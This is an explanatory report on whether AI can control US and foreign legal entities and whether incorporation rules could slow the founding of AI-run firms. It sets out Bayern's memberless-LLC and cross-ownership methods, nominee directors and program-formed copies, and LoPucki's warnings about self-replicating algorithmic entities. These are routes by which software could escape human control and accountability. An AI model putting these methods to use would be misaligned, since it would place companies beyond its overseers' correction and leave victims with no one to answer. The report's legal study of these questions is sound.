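# AI Control of Legal Entities, and Whether Incorporation Rules Can Slow the Founding of AI-Run Firms

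## What is a legal entity, and where can the state slow its creation?

A legal entity is an organization that the law treats as a person, so it can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The most common kinds in the United States are the corporation and the limited liability company (LLC), a more flexible form whose owners set its internal rules mostly by contract. To create either, a founder submits a short filing to a state office and pays a fee. AI systems can now prepare these filings and make many of a small business's daily decisions. An AI-run firm is a business in which AI makes those decisions, whether or not a human owns it. Some legal scholars argue that software can already control an LLC that has no human owner. If AI-run firms became very numerous, a state that wanted fewer of them would have to find a step in the creation of a company where it could slow their founding.

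### Legal personality and limited liability

Legal personality separates a business from the people in it. An LLC can own property, enter contracts, act as someone's agent and go to court, according to law professor Shawn Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Unincorporated Entities Beyond Business Law*. In practice, the company signs the lease and holds the bank balance, so both stay with the company if a founder dies or sells out. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, an LLC remains a separate legal entity until its founding certificate is cancelled. It may pursue any lawful purpose except banking, whether or not for profit, and the founder doesn't have to tell the state what that purpose is.

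Limited liability protects a company's owners from its debts. In Delaware, an LLC's debts belong to the LLC alone, and the Delaware Code shields members and managers from personal liability based solely on their position in the company. *Company Formations* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives the example of a customer who is injured in a small store and wins a lawsuit. The owners lose what they put into the store, but their house and retirement savings are generally out of reach. In exceptional cases, courts can set this protection aside, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. Someone who wants to try many ventures benefits from forming a separate company for each, because this keeps the failure of one from harming the others.

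A company's owners, called shareholders in a corporation and members in an LLC, hold the rights to its profits. A corporation's board of directors makes the important decisions, and its officers run the business day to day. An LLC doesn't need a board, because its members can run it themselves or appoint a manager, who need not be an owner. A company's registered agent is a person or firm with an address in the state that accepts lawsuits and official notices and passes them on, but has no say in the business.

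None of these people has to be in charge. A nominee is a person who appears as director or owner on behalf of someone else, and a beneficial owner is the human who ultimately owns or controls the entity, directly or through other entities. These may be shell companies, which have no significant business of their own. Delaware's definition of a "person" who can be a member of an LLC includes corporations, trusts and other LLCs, so a search for the owner of one company may lead only to another company.

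### One company, from filing to first payment

Suppose a designer in Ohio wants a Delaware LLC to sell a software subscription. She first needs a registered agent with a real office in Delaware, because the Delaware Code forbids agents to work solely through a virtual office or a mail forwarding service. Most businesses hire a firm for this, according to the state's guide for founders. She must give the agent the name, business address and telephone number of a human contact, who can be an employee or other designated person and need not be an owner. Since January 2019, the state has also required agents to take steps to verify customers' identities. GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) describes this as checking information against government lists, such as the Treasury's sanctions list. A private firm therefore makes the first identity check, but the state can refuse to file formation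 papers from an agent that breaks the rules.

The next step is the founding document, which most states call articles of organization and Delaware calls a certificate of formation. It must give the company's name and the registered agent's name and address, and it can include anything else the members choose. An "authorized person" signs it under penalty of perjury, and may do so through an agent who need not show the state any proof of authority. The Secretary of State must then file the certificate if it conforms to law and the fee has been paid. The Delaware Code does not let the office refuse a certificate because the state has enough companies or because the company seems odd.

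State registries also have little history of checking who is filing. When GAO surveyed the 50 states and the District of Columbia for its 2006 report, none verified the identities of founders or company officials, and 45 states said they had no authority to investigate a suspicious filing. That survey is twenty years old and predates Delaware's duty on agents. States still differ a good deal in what they collect. According to GAO, 30 states now require the name and address of an LLC's members or managers; Delaware requires neither.

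The designer's company exists from the moment of filing. It also needs an operating agreement, the contract that sets out who owns the company and how they govern it. Delaware accepts a written, oral or implied agreement. She keeps the agreement herself and does not file it with the state. This is probably the most important gap in the state's records for AI control, because a founder would use the operating agreement to require a manager to follow a program's output.

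The company still needs a tax number and a bank account before anyone can pay her in the ordinary way. The application for the tax number (an employer identification number, issued by the Internal Revenue Service) must name one responsible party. A 2016 federal rule requires banks to identify and verify the beneficial owners of certain companies that open accounts, so the bank is the first party in this process with a legal duty to find the humans who own or control the business. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) eased that duty in February 2026. GAO reports that banks now need to check only when a company opens its first account with them, when new facts cast doubt on what they were told, and when their own risk procedures require it.

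The Corporate Transparency Act would have added another step by requiring companies to report their beneficial owners to the federal government. But FinCEN exempted US companies in March 2025, which released over 99 percent of the entities that the rule had covered. The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announced in August that the exemption was permanent and that FinCEN would delete the data it already held on US persons. The American Bankers Association had objected to the 2025 exemption, arguing that banks alone cannot carry the burden of identifying the owners of high-risk entities, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). At least on the designer's route, the bank is now the only party that must identify the owners.

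### Three ways AI can be involved

An AI system can file papers for a human, as a clerk or formation service would. The human owns the company, and on any ordinary reading of the statute the perjury penalty falls on the human who authorized the signature. A successful filing of this kind is evidence that the software can complete a form and pay a fee, but not that a company can exist without an owner.

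An AI system can also manage a company that a human owns. It might set prices, order stock and answer customers while the owner collects the profit and perhaps reads a monthly summary. Delaware defines a manager as a "person", and its list of persons includes humans and many kinds of organization but not software, so the owner or some other human or entity would presumably hold the formal title. Such a company need not look unusual to a registry or a bank, because the owner is real, gives a true name and passes every check.

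The third possibility is a company that AI controls and no human owns. Bayern claims that LLCs can give software "something that closely resembles legal personhood". One proposed route is the memberless LLC, which continues to exist after its last member has left, though whether courts would accept this is disputed. Scholars use the term "algorithmic entity" for a legal entity in which software makes the decisions without continuing human control. The term can also apply to a human-owned company if the owner has given up control.

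Companies with no human owner and human-owned companies managed by AI call for different safeguards. Those with no human owner are the hardest for the law to handle, since there is no one to name on a bank's form and no one to punish. However, human-owned companies managed by AI seem likely to be more numerous, because they need no new legal theory and one person can own many of them.

### Founding rate, then and now

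The founding rate is the number of new organizations created in a given period, while the number in existence also depends on how long organizations last. In 2004, by GAO's count, founders created 1,068,989 LLCs and 869,693 corporations in the United States, at a time when 3.8 million LLCs and 8.9 million corporations were on file. The yearly number of new LLCs had risen by 92.3 percent since 2001. By July 2025 the registries held more than 35.3 million LLCs and nearly 13.8 million corporations, according to the outlet Legis1, which reported GAO's later figures. The two sets of totals come from different methods, and the later one includes companies whose status is unknown, so they give only a rough measure of growth. Many of these entities are not firms in the everyday sense, since some only hold a house or another company. A person can also run a business without a legal entity, as a sole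 proprietor with full personal liability, and one LLC can house several lines of business. A limit on new entities would therefore be an imperfect limit on new firms.

American states once rationed incorporation. Anyone who wanted to form a corporation needed the legislature to pass a special act, or charter, and Lamoreaux and Novak describe early legislatures handing out charters to reward political favorites. Sylla and Wright (2013), in *Corporation formation in the antebellum United States in comparative context*, counted 22,419 businesses that the states chartered by special statute between 1790 and 1860. In 2004, Americans created that many companies every four days or so. General incorporation laws removed the limit by letting anyone who met set conditions form a corporation without a vote of the legislature. New York had such a law for manufacturers by 1811. That year, 13 manufacturing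 companies were formed by special act and 11 under the general law, according to Lamoreaux's *Manufacturing companies chartered in New York*. In 1814, the figures were 4 and 39. Other states changed more slowly. Early general laws also carried many restrictions, and legislatures kept granting better terms to their supporters until state constitutions banned special charters, according to a Cato Institute research brief (2020). Nor did a general law guarantee that many companies would form. In 1819, New York gained only one manufacturing company under its general law.

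As that last figure illustrates, the legal steps are usually a small part of starting a business. A founder also needs a product, customers, money and workers, and for most founders these have been far bigger obstacles than a certificate and a fee. If AI can write the product, keep the books and deal with customers for little money, the legal steps will become a larger share of the cost of starting another firm. Can those steps then limit how many firms people, or their AI systems, create?

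### Costs per company and checks per person

How much a requirement slows someone who is founding many companies depends largely on whether its burden grows with each one. Filing fees do add up. The Delaware Code sets a charge of $70 for a certificate of formation, and LegalZoom, which sells filing services, puts the total formation fee at $110. At that rate, a thousand companies would cost $110,000 in formation fees, before any payment to registered agents. But a person with a valid passport and a clean record can use them to pass the identity check for her hundredth company as well as her first. The table shows the steps the designer would face if she kept founding companies.

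| Step | Who checks, and what | Must it come before the company exists? | What the hundredth company adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agent | The agent checks the customer's identity | Yes | Another agent's fee; the same customer |
| Certificate of formation | The state checks form and payment | Yes | Another filing fee |
| Operating agreement | No one outside the company | No | A copy of the last one |
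| Tax number | The tax authority takes the name of one responsible party | No | Another application |
| Bank account | The bank verifies beneficial owners | No | Another application; the same owners |

The bank's check falls between the two types. A bank must repeat it for each new corporate customer, which takes time, but the same human can pass it each time. The bank may grow suspicious of someone with a hundred companies and turn her away. That would be a real limit, but the bank would set it rather than the registry.

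Where registration requires little beyond fees and an agent, very few people can set up many companies, even without AI. Cowboy State Daily's *Are Wyoming's Secretive LLC Laws Making State A "Haven For Scammers?"* (2024) reported that hundreds of businesses had registered at one property in Lander, Wyoming, and that 17 registrations tied to the address arrived in a single night. All 17 companies claimed to have no business assets in the state.

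A state could use checks on individuals to limit the number of companies, either by capping how many one human may own or manage or by requiring a different human for each. Either rule would give founders a reason to hire nominees, and for each company beyond the cap they would also have to pay for the use of someone else's name.

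## Can software control a company with no human owner under existing law?

In the United States, software can probably control a company with no human owner, although Bayern, the chief proponent of the idea, cites no court ruling on such a company. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) argued that some state LLC laws allow a company to continue with no members, and that a program could then run it. The program can use the company's powers because a contract treats the program's output as the company's decision. Bayern considers the company, not the software, to be the legal person.

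Many contracts depend on facts nobody knows at signing, such as next year's wheat price. A contract can also depend on a program's output, as long as a court can verify what the output was. In *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017), Bayern called agreements "isomorphic with algorithms", meaning that an enforceable agreement can give legal effect to whatever state a program is in. An operating agreement, which governs a whole company, is also a contract.

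### Bayern's four steps

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the method in four steps. Suppose the designer in Ohio wants her subscription business to continue without her.

1. She forms an LLC that its members manage, with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company takes whatever actions the program determines, within any limits she writes in.
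3. She transfers the program's hardware, and any intellectual property in the program, to the company.
4. She withdraws, which leaves the company with no members.

Nobody disputes that one person can form an LLC or that an LLC can own property. Lauren Scholz, a colleague of Bayern's, has questioned the second step, arguing that contracts that defer to algorithms may be too indefinite for a court to enforce. Bayern replies that courts already enforce much vaguer contracts, and that a founder can make the agreement as definite as she needs to. Most of the dispute concerns the fourth step.

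The company would still have to obey the law after its founder left. Regulators could act against it, the state could seek to dissolve it, and anyone it harmed could sue. A company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default, so Bayern suggests that the founder might put a lawyer on retainer with power only to defend the company in court. In 2014 he doubted that software could respond properly to a summons, but this is probably less of an obstacle now.

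### What the statutes provide

The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act is a model statute from the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts laws for the states, and several states have adopted it. Under the act, one of the events that dissolve an LLC is "the passage of 90 consecutive days during which the company has no members". An LLC can lose its members for ordinary reasons, and Bayern gives the example of a family company in which the last surviving parent dies and the children then have thirty days to decide whether to become members.

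A founder can probably replace the ninety days with a much longer period. LLC statutes contain mandatory rules, which bind every company, and default rules, which apply unless the operating agreement replaces them. The uniform act's list of mandatory rules includes court-ordered dissolution but not the 90-day rule. Bayern conceded in 2014 that this omission might be an oversight, but that now seems less likely, because an official comment to the 2013 revision describes all the dissolution events as default rules, apart from dissolution by a court or a state agency. The act also lets the operating agreement govern "the activities of the company and the conduct of those activities" and require an outsider's approval for any amendment, so the founder could make the agreement very hard to change.

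New York's act dissolves an LLC "at any time there are no members", with an exception. *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a comparison of US, German, Swiss and UK law by Bayern, Burri and four other legal scholars, says the exception covers 180 days or any "other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Delaware's act states a general policy of giving "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract" and to the enforceability of LLC agreements.

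None of these clauses mentions software or expressly allows an LLC to last forever without members. Bayern infers that an LLC can do so because the time limit is a default. A New York judge could reasonably hold that a "period" has to end, although a founder might respond by specifying a period of several centuries. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) accepts Bayern's larger conclusion about software and companies but calls the memberless reading questionable under both the uniform act and New York law.

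### Two companies that own each other

Cross-ownership, in which two entities are each other's only owners, avoids the problem of an LLC having no members. The designer forms two LLCs, A and B, as the sole member of each, and gives both an operating agreement that defers to the program. She then has each LLC admit the other as a member, and withdraws from both.

A's only member is now B, and B's only member is A. Since one LLC can be a member of another, each company always has a member, and the 90-day period never begins. The arrangement also leaves no human with the power to amend the operating agreements. In an ordinary one-member LLC, the member can amend the agreement at any time, but here A's member is B, which acts as the program determines. A founder who did not want the program to have this power either would need to restrict amendments in both agreements.

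LoPucki considers this method sounder and concludes that it would probably work under the LLC laws of all or nearly all US jurisdictions. Corporate law is more restrictive. Delaware bars a corporation's majority-owned subsidiary from voting shares in its parent, because directors could otherwise use those shares to keep themselves in office. Typical LLC statutes have no such rule, according to Bayern. Neither A nor B would need to vote anyway, because the operating agreements already direct what each company does.

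Humans can also remain as members without having any real say. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members, chosen largely at random and paid a small sum to join. Every business decision outside the program's control requires approval from 990 members, and the founder pays twenty of them to promise to vote no, which leaves at most 980 votes for any change. The company could give a registry a thousand real names, but those members could not change what the program does. Bayern adds that four sympathetic humans would probably be enough in practice, if the operating agreement required all four to consent before anyone interfered.

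He thinks it would not work well for the founder to stay on as sole member and promise to leave the program alone, because she could change her mind, rewrite the agreement and take the money.

### Would a court accept it?

Scherer made the main legal objection in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) and in earlier blog posts. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", and Scherer concludes, in words that Bayern quotes, that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". He also argues that legislators expected humans to have ultimate control, citing clauses that give management to members or managers and the New York act's use of "him or her" for a manager.

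Bayern answers that the New York definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and that a separate section of the same act deals specifically with LLCs that have no members. The pronouns are weak evidence, because companies have managed other companies in New York for decades. Several states also permit LLCs without members outright. Virginia's statute covers an LLC that has no members when it is formed, and sets no default deadline for adding one. The uniform act also allows a company to form before anyone joins it. Lawyers call these shelf companies, because their creators hold them in reserve for later use.

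This is a good answer to the claim that an LLC can never lack members. It is weaker support for an LLC that lacks them permanently, and Bayern acknowledges that existing memberless companies serve more limited purposes than the one he proposes. He also argues, correctly, that dissolution would not end the company at once, since winding up can take years and people other than members can do it. But a company that is winding up is supposed to be settling its business, so this would not help a founder who wanted it to trade indefinitely.

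Scherer also argues more broadly that judges would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it, whatever the statute's literal wording. Bayern thinks Scherer overlooks how the question would reach a court. He imagines a robot-controlled LLC that buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000, and the neighbors discover that a robot has been running the company and sue. It is unclear what claim they would have, or what a judge should do with the house. Bayern also points out that one-person companies once looked like an abuse of the statutes, but courts came to accept them.

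The house example favors Bayern, because nobody in it has lost anything. The first real case seems more likely to come from an unpaid supplier or a fraud victim, who would have an obvious right to sue. That plaintiff would have a strong reason to attack the structure if doing so gave her a way to reach the founder's own assets. A court might also be less sympathetic to a company designed so that nobody would be answerable for it. But a judge could order the company to pay without deciding whether it needed a member, and courts often avoid questions they do not have to answer.

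Bayern cites no decision on a software-controlled LLC with no human owners, so his view of what courts would do is a prediction, as is Scherer's. The nearest decisions concern more conventional companies. In *McDermott v. Lewis* (1987), which LoPucki discusses, the Delaware Supreme Court let a Delaware subsidiary vote shares in its Panamanian parent because Panamanian law allowed it. The case shows some tolerance for circular ownership, but it did not involve a company with no humans in charge.

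Bayern's position needs only one willing state, because the internal affairs doctrine, a US rule, applies the law of the place where an entity was formed to its governance. Bayern also argues that even if courts everywhere refused, they would have trouble finding these companies, since operating agreements are private and a founder could falsely name someone as a member. This second argument is about enforcement, and a company that survives because its founder lied to the registry has not gained a legal right to exist.

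### Corporations, partnerships and hired directors

LoPucki extended the argument from LLCs to most other kinds of business entity. He calls an entity "algorithmic" only if a program makes its decisions without human participation and the program's human creator can no longer modify it. Bayern had thought a corporation could not qualify, because corporation statutes require a board of human directors. LoPucki noticed that Delaware requires a board "except as may be otherwise provided" in the statute or the corporation's certificate of incorporation.

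He tested this by forming a Delaware corporation, BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate provided that it would have no board and that an LLC would manage it. The Secretary of State accepted the filing. This is limited evidence, because accepting a document is not a ruling that every clause in it is valid, and the test did not involve putting a program in charge. Other scholars agree that Delaware corporations can operate without a board. If they are right, two corporations could manage each other, just as A and B own each other.

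Many other states base their corporation laws on the Model Business Corporation Act, which lets shareholders agree to eliminate the board. A sole shareholder can do this, and that shareholder can be another company. A limited partnership needs one general partner and one limited partner, and both can be companies. According to LoPucki, a founder could therefore set up any of these forms using entities that the same program controls.

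Where the law requires a human director, the program could hire one. Some nominee directors agree to follow instructions and to resign on request, and LoPucki reports that the busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. The law requires every director to act in the company's interests, but a shareholder who can dismiss a director at any time has considerable influence over how the director interprets those interests. Secret control would be harder in a company that sells shares to the public, because anyone who owns more than 5 percent of the shares must disclose the holding. LoPucki concludes that an algorithmic entity could hide its nature from investors only by committing securities fraud.

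### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

Law outside the United States is generally stricter. LoPucki examined eight foreign jurisdictions and found that all require a company to have at least one member or shareholder. The table gives the legal form he considered most open to software control in each jurisdiction, as the law stood when he wrote.

| Jurisdiction and form | Does the law prohibit circular ownership? | Which humans must the company have? |
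|---|---|---|
| Cayman Islands LLC | No | None |
| Ras Al Khaimah (UAE) offshore company | Weakly | None |
| UK company | Yes | One director |
| Chinese LLC | No | One director and one supervisor |
| German GmbH | No | One director |
| Japanese LLC | No | One representative |
| Indian limited liability partnership | No | Two designated partners |
| Swiss LLC | Yes | One managing director |

German scholars have debated memberless companies for more than a century. The GmbH, the German counterpart of the LLC, can lose its last member by accident, for instance if that member dies and leaves the shares to the company. Bayern and colleagues report that most scholars think such a company can exist only for a transitional period before it dissolves. A minority, beginning with Max Hachenburg in 1915, has held that it could last indefinitely, while others think any transaction that would produce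 one is void. One of the main arguments against a permanent memberless GmbH is that it would have no body to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues think this argument is much weaker if a program can make them.

Cross-ownership might be another route, but the sources conflict. Bayern and colleagues write that the sole member of a GmbH must be a human, while LoPucki found that it can be another company. LoPucki seems to be right, since German companies commonly hold their subsidiaries as GmbHs. Two GmbHs that owned each other would still need human directors, because German law does not allow a company or a program to be a director.

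Swiss law is the clearest obstacle. Every private entity in Switzerland must have a supreme governing body made up of humans, and Bayern and colleagues conclude that a Swiss stock corporation cannot give software practical legal personhood without human involvement. The managing directors of a Swiss LLC have overall management duties that they cannot transfer, so a director who merely passed on a program's instructions would not be fulfilling them. Daniel Häusermann, one of those colleagues, considered Bayern's proposal separately in *Memberless legal entities operated by autonomous systems*. He expected more demand for software-run entities that make profits or do charitable work for humans than for entities with no human beneficiaries.

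The United Kingdom requires one human director and prohibits circular ownership. LoPucki thinks a founder could get around the first requirement by appointing two companies as additional directors to outvote the human. He argues that outside Switzerland and China, the required humans exist mainly so that the authorities have someone to hold accountable, and that nothing obliges them to exercise independent judgment. If he is right, a rule that only requires a named human would not ensure that the human makes the decisions. Bayern and colleagues similarly conclude that the other countries they studied offer broadly comparable openings for software control, but with more restrictions than American LLC law.

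### What a company adds to what software can already do

Software can do some business without any of this. Bitcoin lets a program receive and send money without a bank. Bayern pointed out in 2014 that a program could therefore sell data storage and pay for its own servers. It could also operate vending machines by paying people to install and refill them. He added that this would not take much engineering.

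However, a program without a company has no legal standing in these dealings. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that only a person can be a principal or an agent in agency law, so someone who refills the machines on the program's instructions is not legally its agent. LoPucki adds that a program could not, in its own name, lease property, open a bank account, sue a customer, or contract with an established business. It might pretend to be human, but that would be fraud, and it would risk discovery every time someone asked to meet. A company gives the program a lawful identity, and people are used to dealing with a company through a succession of employees.

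This identity would be less useful to a company with no human owner than LoPucki suggests, because a bank that looked for the humans behind A would find only B. The program could try to operate using only cryptocurrency, or find a human willing to pose as an owner.

The easiest solution is usually to have a human owner. LoPucki quotes Bayern's own observation that software can already do "quite a lot, legally, with a single willing collaborator". A human-owned company can hold a lease and a bank account, so removing the owner adds only independence from that owner. Most founders would see this as a disadvantage, because they would give up control and their right to the profits.

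LoPucki nevertheless thinks some people would set up such a company. A founder could program it to pay her its surplus even though she no longer owned it, or to support a cause after her death. Others might act out of curiosity, as many people who write computer viruses have. Some might hope to escape liability. LoPucki argues that if the program later arranged a crime, prosecutors might be unable to prove that the founder intended it. Bayern is more doubtful about this motive, at least in civil cases, because an LLC does not protect people from liability for their own negligence, and releasing a dangerous program could well be negligent.

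### Why LoPucki thinks these entities are dangerous

LoPucki expects algorithmic entities to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human in charge is most useful. He considers them worse than a company whose human owner uses the same software, for three reasons. First, a program may carry on despite harms that would stop even a very callous person. Second, the state cannot threaten it with prison, and it has no friends or relatives whose disapproval might restrain it. Third, it can copy itself.

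The first two reasons depend on how completely the human has given up control. An owner who never looks at what her software does will not restrain it either, though the police can still arrest her. Copying matters most for the number of companies. Bayern's method needs a human founder only once, because A is a legal person and can form a third company, C. A would be C's only member from the start, so no human would have to join C or withdraw from it. A could give C an operating agreement that deferred to a copy of the program, and C could do the same for a fourth company.

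Copies would also make the program harder to eliminate. LoPucki imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90 percent likely to ban algorithmic entities. If a program had a company in each, one company would survive on average. If the ten decisions were independent, there would be about a 65 percent chance that at least one jurisdiction would not pass the ban. He thinks copying works less well for humans, partly because a court may disregard the separateness of companies that one person controls. A court could presumably do the same with companies that one program controls, if it could discover the shared control. LoPucki worries more that governments lack information about who controls companies, and that competition for incorporation fees discourages them from collecting it.

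Each copy could be formed in as little as an hour, but not at the lowest price. LoPucki writes that forming an entity can take as little as an hour and cost as little as $70, but his footnote lists Delaware's one-hour service at $1,000. At ordinary speed, the cost is closer to the $110 that the designer paid. Each new Delaware company would also need a registered agent and a human contact, though the same person could presumably be the contact for every copy.

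## What do laws written for autonomous organizations allow?

Bayern and LoPucki rely on company statutes that do not mention software. Since 2018, several US states and the Marshall Islands have passed laws for decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), which are governed wholly or partly by programs on a blockchain. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep. The programs, known as smart contracts, carry out an agreement automatically, for example by releasing a payment once enough members have voted for it. In a typical DAO, people vote on how to use shared money, and the smart contracts follow fixed rules rather than making judgments as an AI system would. Even so, Wyoming passed a law in 2021 that let a smart contract manage a company by itself, then withdrew that permission eight months later.

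### Wyoming's first version

The *Wyoming Decentralized Autonomous Organization Supplement* took effect on July 1, 2021. Under it, a DAO is an LLC whose articles of organization state that it is a DAO. Ordinary LLC law applies where the supplement has no rule, and an existing LLC can become a DAO by amending its articles.

Founders could choose to make a DAO "member managed", with its members making the decisions, or "algorithmically managed". If they didn't choose, it was member managed. The act gave management of an algorithmically managed DAO to "the smart contract", unless the articles or operating agreement provided otherwise. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office's staff summary, *Decentralized autonomous organizations* (2021), describes companies that smart contracts could run "in whole or in part".

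The act also provides that the smart contract prevails if it conflicts with the company's filed articles, except on a few matters such as the company's name and its status as a DAO. This is probably the most useful provision for anyone who wants software to control a company. Scholz had doubted whether a court would enforce an agreement that defers to an algorithm, but here a statute gives the code priority.

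Members of a Wyoming DAO also owe no fiduciary duties (obligations to put another's interests first) to the company or to each other unless its documents impose them. They must still deal in good faith, and the articles or operating agreement must carry a conspicuous notice that members may have fewer rights than in other LLCs. The waiver helps a passive human member, who can leave the program alone without breaching a fiduciary duty to the other members. It makes little difference to the program, which is not a legal person and could not owe a duty anyway.

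In return, the company must include "DAO", "LAO" or "DAO LLC" in its name, so anyone who reads a contract or an invoice can see what kind of company it is. An algorithmically managed DAO could form only if its smart contracts could be updated. The act did not specify who must be able to update them, so an AI system could presumably hold that power.

The articles must also give a public identifier for any smart contract used directly to run the company. The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 54, Senate* (2023) later defined this as a public address for the contract, such as a web link. The Race to the Bottom's *Driving Innovation* (2022), an article on a corporate law blog, objects that few people can read such code and that the link may not lead to the source code. An AI-run firm could reveal even less, because its smart contract might only release money when a certain digital key approves,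 while the AI system that holds the key runs on a private server. Someone reading the contract would see that the key has authority, but not who or what uses it.

The 2021 act listed five events that dissolve a DAO:

- its fixed term ends;
- a majority of members vote to close it, if it is member managed;
- an event named in its smart contracts or other documents occurs;
- it approves no proposals and takes no actions for a year;
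- the Secretary of State orders it to dissolve because it no longer has a lawful purpose.

The members of an algorithmically managed DAO therefore had no right under this list to vote it out of existence.

### Must a member be human?

The 2021 act requires a DAO to have "one (1) or more members", but a member need not be human. Wyoming's LLC law, *Wyo. Stat. § 17-29-102*, defines a member as a "person". The state's general definition of "person", in the Wyoming Legislature's *2021 Wyoming Statutes* (2021), includes individuals, partnerships, corporations and "any other association or entity". Another LLC can therefore be the only member, but a program cannot, on any ordinary reading, because it is neither an individual nor an organization.

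Until March 2022, a founder could form an algorithmically managed DAO with a company as its sole member, and the supplement did not require a human to control either one. The founder could also be a company and did not have to become a member. The supplement came closer than any other Wyoming statute to authorizing what Bayern proposed, but it did not expressly allow a company to operate without humans.

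The filing process would not have revealed such an arrangement. Under the Wyoming Secretary of State's *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Limited Liability Company Instructions* (2021), the filer gives the company's name and addresses, its registered agent, the smart contract's identifier and a contact person, but doesn't have to name the members or provide an identity document. Filing costs $100. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *DAO* (2021), a guide to common questions, gives the annual charge as $60 or 0.02 percent of the company's assets in Wyoming, whichever is greater. A company therefore pays more than the minimum only if it has more than $300,000 of assets in the state.

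### The human-control rule of 2022

The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 16, Senate* (2022) abolished the separate category of algorithmically managed decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs) on March 9, 2022. Members now manage a DAO, either alone or together with any smart contracts, and the articles must describe how far management is algorithmic. Every smart contract that a DAO uses must be upgradeable. The amendments also let a majority of any DAO's members dissolve it.

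Two new grounds for dissolution matter more for AI. A DAO dissolves if all its members have withdrawn, or if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person", meaning a human rather than a company. The Wyoming Legislature's *Wyoming Statutes § 17-31-114* (2026) still contains that wording.

On paper, these grounds for dissolution rule out both of Bayern's main methods if the company registers as a DAO. A memberless DAO dissolves without the grace period that other LLC statutes allow. Two DAOs that own each other each have a member, but they also dissolve because no human controls either of them. A founder probably cannot opt out, because the section lacks the words "unless otherwise provided", which the supplement uses for rules a company may change.

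However, courts enforce the human-control rule, not the registry. Under the Wyoming Legislature's amended *Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-114*, "any interested party" may petition a court, which must order dissolution if it finds that one of the statutory grounds exists. The amendments removed the Secretary of State's power to dissolve a DAO that lacked a lawful purpose, and gave the Secretary no power to act when no human is in control. The Secretary must still dissolve a new DAO whose founder fails to supply a smart-contract identifier within thirty days, whether or not a human controls it.

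Legislators had considered giving the registry a larger role. The Wyoming Legislature's *Decentralized autonomous organizations-amendments* (2022), a draft from January of that year, would have let anyone interested petition the Secretary of State, who would have had ninety days to investigate and respond. According to a staff comment, the petition was a possible trigger "in the event no natural human remained in control of the DAO". Staff added that some had suggested the Secretary might not be the best official to start such an action, and they offered the court procedure that the legislature later adopted.

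This leaves enforcement to people who may know little about the company. The statute requires a DAO to file its own statement of intent to dissolve when a ground for dissolution arises, so a company with no human in control would depend on its software to report the violation. A supplier who is paid on time has little reason to ask who is in charge. The rule seems most likely to matter after a dispute has begun and a creditor or former member wants to shut the company down.

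The section also does not define "control." In a DAO with thousands of voting members, perhaps no single human is in control, and a court that read the word strictly could dissolve many of the organizations the law was meant to attract. A court would have good reason to accept shared control, or an unused power to change the code. But if an unused power is enough, one human who could override an AI system but never does would satisfy the rule. The designer in Ohio would be in that position if she stayed on as owner and stopped reading her monthly summaries.

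The older one-year rule would catch even fewer AI-run firms. The Race to the Bottom reports that legislators meant it to protect consumers from companies that kept running on code after the humans had left. The rule works for an abandoned program that does nothing, but an AI system that fills orders every day is taking actions, so it would never reach a year of inactivity.

### Would an AI-run firm choose this form?

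An ordinary LLC would suit an AI-run firm better for most purposes. Wyoming senator Chris Rothfuss co-chaired the committee that sponsored the 2021 law. In DiCamillo's *State Lawmaker Explains Wyoming's Newly Passed DAO LLC Law* (2021), Rothfuss said that a lawyer familiar with the technology could already have achieved the same result by contract, and that the law made the process easier and cheaper. Bayern's operating agreement is one such contract, and the founder can keep it private.

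The 2022 amendments also narrowed the definition of a smart contract, which must now rely on a blockchain. An AI system that runs on rented servers is not obviously a smart contract, so to use the statute, the founder would have to write a smart contract that acts on the AI system's decisions. She would gain a clearer legal basis for treating code as part of the company's rules, because the amendments allow a smart contract to serve as the operating agreement. She would also have to accept a revealing name, a public identifier, a ban on unchangeable code and the human-control rule.

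She can avoid all of this by not registering as a DAO. The supplement leaves the ordinary LLC law unchanged for any company "that does not elect" DAO status. The Race to the Bottom considers it uncertain whether a DAO can still use an ordinary LLC, and the legislature dropped a sentence from the January draft that would have confirmed that it can. But the word "elect" suggests that the choice is open, and the question would matter little to an AI-run firm with no blockchain.

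### A nonprofit form with a hundred members

Wyoming added a second form in 2024, the decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association (DUNA). The Wyoming Legislature's *SF0050* (2024) requires a DUNA to have at least one hundred members who have joined by mutual consent for a common nonprofit purpose. Their agreement does not have to be in writing, since a court can infer it from what they do.

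A DUNA does not have to register. An unregistered association pays no filing fee and undergoes no identity check when it is created, and the state has no list from which to count such associations. Nouns DAO (2025), which had adopted the form, told legislators in a letter that it supported this approach but wanted the option of registering, partly because registration would help DAOs qualify for bank accounts. It also wrote that adopting the form had not changed its smart contracts or voting procedures.

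The Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 21, Senate* (2026) revised the DUNA law, and the changes took effect on July 1, 2026, according to PolicyRisk. A DUNA whose membership falls below one hundred now automatically becomes an ordinary unincorporated nonprofit association, provided it meets the requirements for one and its own rules don't specify otherwise. The act's opening list of changes does not include a registry. To transfer land, a DUNA must record a statement with the name or title of the person authorized to do so. Someone who sues a DUNA must serve its agent or an administrator, or a member if neither can be found.

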